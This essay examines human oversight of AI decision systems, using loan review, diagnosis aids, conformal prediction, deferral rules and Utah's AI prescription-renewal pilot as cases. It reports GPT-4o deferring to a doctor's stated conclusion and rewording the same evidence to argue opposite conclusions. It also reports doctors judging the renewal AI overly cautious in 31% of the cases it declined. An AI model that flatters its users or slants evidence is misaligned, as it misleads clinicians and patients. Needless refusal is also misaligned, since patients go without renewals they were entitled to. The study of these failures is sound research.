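In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 5% of cases. The reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 1% of its correct recommendations has an override rate of 2.95% and lowers the final error rate to 3.95%. Another reviewer, who corrects only 20% of the errors and overturns about 2.05% of the correct recommendations, has the same override rate but raises the final error rate to 5.95%.

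Time per case can rule out some claims of careful review, since nobody can read a 60-page file in 50 seconds. A long time proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. The software should therefore also record which documents the reviewer opened. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

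Planted errors measure *c* directly. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, and advises organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on human review of AI agents inside AI companies, proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past everyone and the time from an agent's action to its repair. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that planted errors may overstate how well people detect natural ones, perhaps because invented mistakes are easier to spot.

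The same paper gives a rule for auditing the cases in which everyone agreed. To support a claim that their error rate is below *q*, an organisation needs to audit roughly 3/*q* of them and find no errors. For an error rate below 1%, a bank would need about 300 audits with no errors, and more if it found any.

The bank can measure how much the system changes outcomes, which none of these figures shows, by deciding a random sample of cases without it. Suppose the bank receives 4,000 applications a month and withholds the score for 200 of them, chosen at random. If officers approve 62% of those and 54% of the rest, the system appears to lower approvals by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This measures only the system's net effective influence, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The bank can later use repayments to compare the two groups of decisions, but only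 for the loans it made. The sample also gives officers practice at judging unaided, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats as a condition of competent review. However, it harms any applicant for whom the system would have prevented a mistake.

### One loan application in two designs

Ruth Adeyemi, a fictional self-employed caterer, applies for a £12,000 loan to buy a van. She usually earns £3,100 a month, but she had no income for three months last year while she recovered from an operation. The bank's system averages her income over twelve months, which gives £2,325. It estimates a 14% risk of default, above the bank's limit of 10%, and recommends refusal. A hospital letter on page 4 of her application explains the gap.

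In the sign-off design, a loan officer opens a screen that shows "Decline", the risk estimate and the words "insufficient income". The statements and the letter are on another tab. The officer has a long queue, sees nothing odd and clicks "Confirm" after 50 seconds, and the software sends the refusal.

In the other design, the officer makes a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, the software cannot carry out that recommendation itself, and a second person handles disagreements. The officer sees the application and its documents but no score. After six minutes, the officer enters "approve" and writes that Adeyemi's income was steady apart from a medical absence explained on page 4. The software locks the entry and then shows the recommendation to decline. The officer reviews the case for another minute, notices that the average includes the three months without income, and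 keeps the first answer.

Because the locked answer differs from the system's, the software sends the file to a second officer, who sees neither answer. The second officer reads the file for seven minutes, records "approve" and then sees the other two answers. Under the bank's rules, the second officer settles disputed cases. The payment system accepts the approval because it comes from that officer's credential, includes a reason and matches the current version of the application. If Adeyemi had meanwhile changed the amount to £15,000, the approval would no longer be valid.

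| Record | Sign-off | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own judgement | None | "Approve", with a reason and page number, locked before the score appeared |
| System's output | "Decline", 14% risk | The same, with the model version and the time the officer first saw it |
| Response to the output | "Confirmed" | Kept "approve" because the average included a medical absence |
| Second opinion | None | "Approve", recorded before seeing either earlier answer |
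| What released the outcome | One click | The second officer's credential and reason, tied to one version of the application |
| Staff time | 50 seconds | 14 minutes |

Sign-off could still have led to an approval if the officer had been careful, and an officer using the combined design could have missed page 4. If the first officer had also chosen to decline, there would have been no disagreement and probably no second reading. A bank that worries more about wrongful refusals could send every proposed refusal to a second officer. But if Adeyemi complains, the sign-off record will show an investigator only that someone clicked, while the combined design's records will show who considered the hospital letter and what they made of it.

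### Time and deference

The design takes less staff time than the 17-fold difference between 50 seconds and 14 minutes suggests. Reading 400 applications carefully already takes five officers a combined 40 hours. Spending a minute per application to compare answers adds nearly seven hours. If 16.4% of cases go to a second officer for seven minutes each, that adds just under eight more. The total is about 54 hours, which requires seven officers. Most of that time goes to reading the files, which a real sign-off would also require.

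A bank with one officer for 400 applications cannot review each one closely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests varying oversight with the stakes, so that a person approves each decision that is above a certain value or affects a vulnerable group, and staff monitor the rest for exceptions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and argues that, at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded automated actions catches more errors than having a person approve every action. That argument concerns security actions that an organisation can reverse, but a refused loan or a missed diagnosis is often harder to put right.

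People can also defer to the system even when they must record their own judgement first. An officer may enter a hasty first answer, expecting to correct it after seeing the score, or learn to predict the score and enter that. Sending disagreements to a colleague for a second reading can make this worse, because agreeing with the system avoids extra work. The software can remove part of the incentive by comparing the system's output with the locked first answer, so that officers can't cancel the second reading by changing their minds. Officers can still guess the score in advance, but planted errors and cases decided without the system should reveal the habit.

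Like sign-off, all six patterns depend on conditions outside the software. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, lists reviewers' capacity and expertise, and the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override.

### The person being judged

All six patterns focus mainly on the professional who uses the system. Ji objects that research on human oversight usually centres on this professional and neglects the person affected by the decision. A judge or recruiter may exercise sound judgement while that person has no chance to understand or question the decision. Wei and Shu's proposal has this limitation, since their "contestability" lets authorised personnel reject an output but gives no such power to the people it affects.

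Canada's visa system shows how far the two kinds of protection can diverge. Das and colleagues compared the immigration department's impact assessment with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration. On paper, the system has a human decision-maker for every refusal, logs of overrides, tests for bias and a decision-tree model that reviewers praised for its transparency. Many of the supporting documents are not public. In the forums, applicants tried to work out from one another's experiences how much money or property an officer would want to see. One asked whether C$1,500 was enough for a layover of about four hours, after a friend who reported that amount was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds.

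The posts show that safeguards inside an institution can leave applicants uncertain. IRCC rated the system's impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only approvals. Applicants wrote about delays and refusals that affected job offers and a family's support during a pregnancy. The posts are not a representative sample, only about 5% of them concerned the visa type in question, and they cannot show whether the sorting tool affected any particular case.

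IRCC told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can request reconsideration. It keeps its sorting rules secret to prevent fraud, a legitimate concern because applicants could tailor their forms to published rules. But Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told the same outlet that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified their file. They can contest a refusal, but they may not learn whether the sorting contributed to it.

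To protect the affected person, a system needs features that people outside the organisation can use. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that a public record of an automated action should explain, among other things, how an affected person can obtain a review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* says that a different judge should re-examine the case, and that organisations should track how often appeals succeed and how long they take. A low number of appeals is poor evidence of satisfaction, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

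Ji adds that people can usually appeal only after an institution has defined what counts as merit or risk. Adeyemi could prove that her income had recovered, but she could not question the bank's decision to average it over twelve months. She could have explained the three months without income much earlier if someone had asked. A message asking about them would have taken a minute to send and might have made the second officer's reading unnecessary, but no one in either design contacted her before deciding.

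## The case for showing evidence without a recommendation

In a judgement-first design, the loan officer still sees the system's recommendation eventually. Some researchers would leave it out altogether. They argue that a recommendation fixes the user's attention on one answer and the reasons for it, so the system should supply only evidence for the user to judge. An officer handling Ruth Adeyemi's loan would see that her income was steady before and after a three-month gap and that a hospital letter covers those months, but would not see "Decline" or a 14% risk.

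### Evaluative AI

The best-known version of this approach is *evaluative AI*, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster because its reasons all support its own choice, so someone who prefers a different answer learns little about whether that answer is good. Miller thinks a system is still like Bluster if it hides its recommendation until the person has answered.

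In evaluative AI, the person proposes a hypothesis and the system returns evidence for and against it. Miller's example is a tool that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion, without choosing among them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, selects it and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then select melanoma and compare the evidence.

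Miller bases the design on research showing that experts tend to start with a hunch and test it. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the trainees who did best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

The software needs some way to measure evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the *weight of evidence*, which compares how often a fact occurs when a hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false:

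*weight = log [P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | not hypothesis)]*.

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a three-month gap in income appears in 12% of the files of borrowers who later defaulted and 4% of the files of those who repaid. Its weight in favour of default is log 3, or about 1.1. Six years with the same bank appears in 20% of the first group's files and 50% of the second's, so its weight is log 0.4, or about −0.9. The two weights add up to about 0.2, which slightly favours default. Le and colleagues also let the person adjust how much each fact counts. An officer who has read the hospital letter could set the gap's weight to zero, and the remaining evidence would favour repayment. Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent, so if two facts reflect the same illness, the total would count that illness twice.

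### Two experiments on evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no answer. When the model was wrong, the first group chose the same answer as the model 74% of the time and the second group 53%. When it was right, the first group chose a different answer 18% of the time and the second group 24%. Both groups took about 18 minutes, and the second gave slightly better probability estimates.

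The researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours withholding its answer. Most organisations would not buy such a model. Without a recommendation, people avoided 20.6 percentage points of wrong agreement and lost 6.6 points of correct agreement. If a model is right in a share *p* of cases, and people react to it in the same way, withholding its answer can produce more correct choices only if

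*20.6(1 − p) > 6.6p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 76%. Even that is generous, because someone who rejects a wrong price may pick another wrong one.

A second experiment used a model that was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to that break-even point. In this experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could click to see evidence for and against an above-median income. Kornowicz measured error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The evaluative AI group scored 0.230, against 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people with no help, but the differences were not statistically significant.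 The evaluative AI group took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for the recommendation group, and only 63% of its members opened the evidence every time. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned 1.6 of the individual's characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people without AI, so the evidence seems to have replaced some of their own analysis.

Neither experiment fully tests Miller's proposal, which is for experts who are accountable for infrequent, serious decisions and have their own hypotheses. An amateur guessing a stranger's income has few hypotheses of their own.

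### Questions and summaries

Evaluative AI still does much of the analysis. Holmberg and colleagues place it in the middle of the automation scale because it generates evidence without the person's involvement. They contrast it with the Reflection Machine, which only generates questions from the data and the person's own reasoning. In Adeyemi's case, the question "What explains the three months without income?" would have led the officer to read page 4 or make a phone call.

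In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students investigated climate change with a language model that pressed them for evidence and raised counter-arguments they had missed, but would not make the decision for them. People don't always welcome such help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) added AI-generated questions to an AI's suggestions, and the results suggest that the questions made the task feel more manageable but lowered trust in the suggestions.

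Language models can also extract facts from a file and put them in order, and they can read technical documents well. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, a model identified the diagnosis from radiology reports with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for ten human readers, though on only 23 cases. But deciding what a doctor needs to see is a different task, and a model that identifies diagnoses well could still leave an important detail out of a summary.

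### How prediction sets work

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. It narrows the options without picking one. The usual method, split conformal prediction, works with any model that gives each possible answer a score. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the steps:

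1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate *α*. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer and list each one that is at or below the threshold.

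The method then guarantees that

*P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α*.

Suppose a clinic has 19 skin lesions with confirmed diagnoses and wants 90% coverage. It uses the 18th lowest score, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that score is 0.78, the list includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.78, or 22%. For a new patient, the model gives basal cell carcinoma 46%, melanoma 27%, actinic keratosis 18% and the other four diagnoses no more than 4% each, so the doctor sees basal cell carcinoma and melanoma. For 95% coverage, the clinic uses the 19th lowest score. If that is 0.93, the cut-off falls to 7% and the list also includes actinic keratosis.

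The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new case and the old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 old scores. It falls in the first 18 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the true diagnosis is on the list. If the clinic calibrated the tool on referrals from specialists and now uses it on photographs that patients take at home, the assumption fails and the guarantee may not hold.

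Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over many cases. A tool could cover 93% of 900 patients with common conditions and 63% of 100 with rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers wrongly describe the sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. Designers can calibrate separately for each group, but that takes more data. With 19 cases, the clinic could guarantee 99% coverage only by listing every diagnosis, and it would need at least 99 cases to guarantee it with a shorter list. Rare, serious errors are even harder to rule out. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three medical imaging settings. It succeeded in two at a limit of 5% but in none at 1%, because the researchers had too few severe cases to certify that limit even with no errors.

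### Deciding from a shortlist

A shortlist can preserve an answer that a single recommendation would lose. When the cancer models in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) ranked the wrong label first, their shortlist, called a prediction set, still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set contained three labels, which showed that a marker used to choose treatment was uncertain and needed another laboratory test. Sets can also mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cervical cells reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

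How useful a prediction set is depends on its reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who can recognise the right answer on sight and someone who guesses at random. The expert will find the right answer whenever the set contains it. If sets of three answers contain the right one 95% of the time, the guesser will be right only 32% of the time and would do better with a decent recommendation.

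Showing people a model's likely answers can improve their accuracy, but many still follow the model when it is wrong. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of conformal sets, which are lists of likely answers that grow longer when the model is unsure. People were more accurate with these than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people questions on which a model had low confidence, along with its two likeliest answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain of 5 points was not statistically significant, and 61% of people still adopted its suggestion.

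Another experiment restricted people's choices as well as informing them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI rated the squares, and players could choose only from the best-rated ones. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone, so people added something even though the AI was much better at the game than they were.

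But the players could not choose a blocked square. With the same design in a clinic, the software would decide which diagnoses a doctor could not make. If its lists included the patient's condition 95% of the time, the doctor could not select the correct diagnosis for about one patient in 20. A doctor who can add to the list still makes the final decision, but may also add wrong answers. The experiment did not test that version.

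Prediction sets also help less with yes-or-no decisions. If a bank can only approve or decline, a set with one answer is a recommendation, and a set with both shows the officer only that the model's prediction is uncertain. The approach suits diagnosis better than lending or decisions about whether to reject a job applicant.

### The roles given to language models

A language model can act as judge, adviser, critic or clerk, depending on its instructions. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models that help people decide and identified 17 such roles. A model that judges a case leaves the person little to do except agree or disagree, while one that processes data or prompts the person to reason leaves more of the decision to them. Only two papers described a model instructed to support someone's reasoning without giving a definite answer. Designers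 also combine roles, as in 48 of the papers, so a tool that organises a file may then judge it.

Chappidi and colleagues tested whether a model's role affects its accuracy by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 radiology reports and asking whether each showed a blood clot in the lung. They left out reports that used "embolism" or similar terms, because those words would have made the task too easy. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, and both extremes came when the model judged whether another AI's prediction was accurate. It was most accurate when the other AI had predicted a clot and least accurate when the other AI had predicted none.

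In another role, the model gave a second opinion after being told a doctor's conclusion. For six reports, it agreed with the doctor whether it was told the doctor had found a clot or had found none. It was also more likely to defer to a doctor who had found none, which could lead to missed clots. No clinicians took part, so the experiment shows how the role changes the model's output but not how it affects a doctor's decision.

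In evaluative AI, the person offers a hypothesis first, and a model that defers to a doctor's hypothesis may present a stronger case for it than the facts support. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared a model's answers to the same cases when it was given no clinician's opinion, an expert's opinion or a poor one, and found that clinicians' input steered the model toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. One remedy is for the system to prepare the evidence on every plausible hypothesis before the doctor enters one, so that the doctor's choice affects only which evidence is displayed.

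### How evidence can steer

A system that leaves out the recommendation is still not neutral, because someone has to choose which facts to show, in what order and in what words. A reader in a hurry may read only the first few lines.

Changing only the wording of an explanation can make the same evidence seem to support opposite conclusions. Chappidi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain opposite conclusions about the same report. It described a small defect in an artery as "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" when arguing that there was a clot, but wrote that the same defect might not meet the threshold for a definite diagnosis when arguing that there wasn't. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutrally worded explanation, but were no more accurate.

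An omission from a summary is harder to notice than a recommendation. If a ten-line summary of Adeyemi's loan application mentions three months without income but leaves out the hospital letter, the officer will probably refuse the loan and believe the judgement was their own. A "Decline" on the screen would at least have shown the officer an opinion to question. A summary can therefore influence a decision as much as a recommendation while attracting less scrutiny, including legal scrutiny. Colorado's law, for example, excludes some tools that only summarise or organise information.

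People can also follow evidence as uncritically as they follow advice. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Defenders can reply that a system that makes recommendations also selects and words its evidence, and that the recommendation adds further influence. Designers can reduce the influence that remains without a recommendation by varying the order of the evidence and giving both sides equal space. They can test for omissions by planting a decisive document in, say, 200 files and counting how many summaries mention it. They can also let the person make the first list. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), a person proposes a set of answers and the AI refines it, so the software can add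 what the person overlooked but does not control the starting point.

### The cost of withholding a good answer

A more serious objection is that the system's answer may be better than the person's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly by themselves and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation did not help further. If the designers had withheld the answer to protect people's independence, about 13 more answers in every 100 would have been wrong. Similar errors in a cancer clinic could include missed tumours, and a bank would refuse more people who could have repaid.

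The AI in that experiment was right about 76% of the time, so people would have done even better by accepting all its answers. That weakens the case both for withholding those answers and for having a person decide. A person is most useful when they have information the system lacks. Hullman and colleagues show that in such cases even a well-calibrated probability can make a decision worse, if the person trusts it over their own stronger information. An officer who has spoken to Adeyemi's surgeon should not let a 14% risk estimate outweigh that conversation.

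The system does not have to treat every case the same way. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies how software can learn when to show a person information and when to withhold it. Prediction sets already do something similar. They give one answer when the model is confident and several when it is not.

Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when there are many decisions to make. A bank with 400 applications a day would struggle to have officers explore the evidence for each one, whereas a hospital team that meets weekly to discuss a dozen cancer patients has the time and expertise to do so.

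## The case for letting the system decide under set conditions

A bank with 400 loan applications a day and too few officers to study them can also let software decide the applications it handles reliably and send the rest to officers. People who favour this design accept that the software is then a deciding system. They want proof that the software is reliable before it gets that power, and they would not require a person to review every case afterwards.

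### When review makes things worse

As the arithmetic of sign-off showed, a reviewer who overturns too many correct recommendations can leave more errors than the system would make alone. This risk grows as the system improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn. Review also delays every case and costs money.

The system should be compared with the decision a person would otherwise get, and some people would get none. A better reviewer would help, but a specialist's accuracy does not matter to a patient who will never see one. In Utah, which is testing AI that renews prescriptions, an estimated 22.1% of adults have no primary care provider, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get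 an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of stroke.

The office also compares the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve renewal requests from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah already allows pharmacists to give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Holding only the AI to a higher standard could leave patients with a worse way to renew a prescription, or no way at all. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the AI exchanges text messages with a stranger about a long-term illness, the kind of case in which missing records matter most.

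The size of the benefit is uncertain. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, which runs the renewal service, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. Faster renewals could therefore prevent only some of those deaths. About three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

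### The deferral rule

A system does not have to decide every case or none. *Deferral* is the system's handing of a case to a person because its expected error there is too high. The system should keep a case when

*p*ₛ*L* < *p*ₕ*L* + *c*,

where *p*ₛ is the probability that the system gets this case wrong, *p*ₕ is the probability that the person would, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of the person's review, including any harm from delay.

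Suppose a wrong decision about a prescription costs $1,000 on average, a doctor gets 2% of such cases wrong and a review costs $15. Sending a case to the doctor then costs $20 in expected errors plus $15 for the review, or $35 in total, so the system should keep any case where its own chance of error is below 3.5%. If a wrong decision costs $10,000, the limit falls to 2.15%. As the stakes rise, the price of a review matters less, and the system should keep only cases where its chance of error is close to the doctor's or lower. If a wrongful renewal does more harm than a wrongful refusal, each needs its own value of *L*.

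The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that when a system estimates a 2% chance of error, it is wrong in about 2% of such cases. Suppose an overconfident system estimates a 2% risk when the true risk is 6%. It keeps the case because its estimated loss is $20 and the doctor would cost $35, but the true expected loss is $60. Calibration on average is not enough, because a system's estimates could be accurate across all patients and still too low for those with kidney disease.

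A system also cannot allow for evidence it never receives. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys are failing but the system has only pharmacy records, it may give the low risk estimate that is right for most patients with those records and keep a case it should have handed over.

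The other probability, *p*ₕ, is also hard to estimate. A doctor's average error rate is the wrong figure because cases difficult for software are often difficult for doctors too. Deferral helps only if the person does better than the software on those cases, or at least well enough to justify the cost.

### Learning when to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed a method in which the system sets aside cases when its own confidence is low, regardless of who will decide them instead. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, in which developers train the system on records of people's decisions as well as on the right answers, so that it can learn which cases people decide better than it does.

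Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied the idea to medical images in 2023 with a method called CoDoC. It uses an existing AI's confidence score and clinicians' past performance to decide whether to accept the AI's reading or ask a clinician. Using past British mammograms, the researchers estimated that it would cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. They worked from old records, so no clinician responded to cases the system handed over.

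More recent research deals with staffing. In 2024, Jean Alves and colleagues added limits on how many cases each person can take, and reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with simulated fraud analysts. Also in 2024, Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues designed a system that can adapt to an unfamiliar person from a few examples of their decisions.

Unlike simulated analysts, real people get tired and may react to the fact that the AI has handed them a case. In a 2022 study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, people classified wildlife photographs more accurately when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. A clinic that uses deferral therefore has to design what the doctor sees as well as the rule that selects the cases.

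### Conditions for autonomy

Before an organisation lets a system keep any cases, it should be able to show:

- measured performance against humans on the same population;
- a narrow set of permitted actions;
- outcomes that someone can reverse;
- reliable abstention when the system is unsure or lacks information;
- monitoring for drift, meaning changes in the cases or in the system's accuracy over time;
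- a working appeal to a person;
- someone who accepts liability for its errors.

The comparison has to use the same population because a system that beats specialists at a teaching hospital may do worse at a rural clinic with different patients and equipment. A narrow set of actions makes testing feasible because doctors can check how software handles each of 190 medicines, but not everything a doctor might do for a patient. Reversibility only partly limits the harm from errors that testing missed, since stopping a blood thinner does not undo the bleeding it has already caused.

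To test abstention, an organisation can give the system cases that it ought to hand over and count how many it decides itself. Good results can go out of date, because a system that passed in January may be serving different patients by June, or its supplier may have replaced the underlying model.

An appeal can catch errors the system made confidently, which deferral never sends to a person. The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to decide the case and should not simply rerun the software. Liability gives the company a reason to maintain the other conditions. A company that pays for reviews but not for errors will behave as if *L* were close to zero, and under the deferral rule its system would then decide almost every case without human review.

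### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

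Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind it, reported the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They recruited 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the photographs after four hours of training, and a specialist reading centre graded a more detailed set of images for comparison. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them, or 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, or 89.5%. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

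The errors had unequal consequences. The 65 patients the software wrongly flagged would have had an unnecessary specialist appointment, which would have corrected the mistake. The 25 it wrongly cleared would have waited a year for another screening. The trial also compared the software with a demanding reference standard, not with the ophthalmologists who would otherwise have examined these patients.

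The FDA authorised the device only for adults aged 22 or over without a previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. It advised against using it in pregnancy, when the disease can progress quickly, or for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The software does not check for other eye diseases, so someone with glaucoma could get a negative result and wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy. These limits made it possible to test the device on the task it would perform.

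A later trial, reported by Risa Wolf and colleagues in 2024, supports the argument about access. The researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 64% of the patients flagged by the AI then saw a specialist, so the faster decision did not ensure treatment.

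The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and its product LumineticsCore. It has said it accepts liability for the software's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The FDA has authorised competing products, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for autonomous screening in 2021. Adoption was slow at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 insurance claims for such screening up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes.

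### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026 under an agreement that suspends some state rules for a trial. The patient pays $4 and chooses from about 190 medicines. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The software verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and looks for newer prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.

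The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. It must send complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal.

The agreement loosens supervision in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic must complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before the software can send renewals without prior approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in the middle stage, whereas the agreement calls for a review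 of every case. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, among other things, but sets no minimum rate.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97% if it includes cases in which the first doctor wanted more information but a second thought the renewal appropriate. This gives each recommendation two chances to pass, so a more balanced test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved. Doctors found the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That could spare patients a wait, but the adjusted system would need new tests.

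The AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September, according to figures that Nonalgorithmic takes from an investigation by local journalists, so at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached 250 completed renewals. Both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals under review, which is 0.6% of all requests, or more than 2% of the completed ones if all 13 were among them.

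### Missing records and uncertain liability

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds that patients' health has changed when he sees them after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the supervised stage, but it cannot justify ending the supervision.

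In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the list of medicines excluded those that need routine laboratory tests. But the original list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests for safe use. The office decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or else see a doctor by video, because a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before any renewal of a blood thinner.

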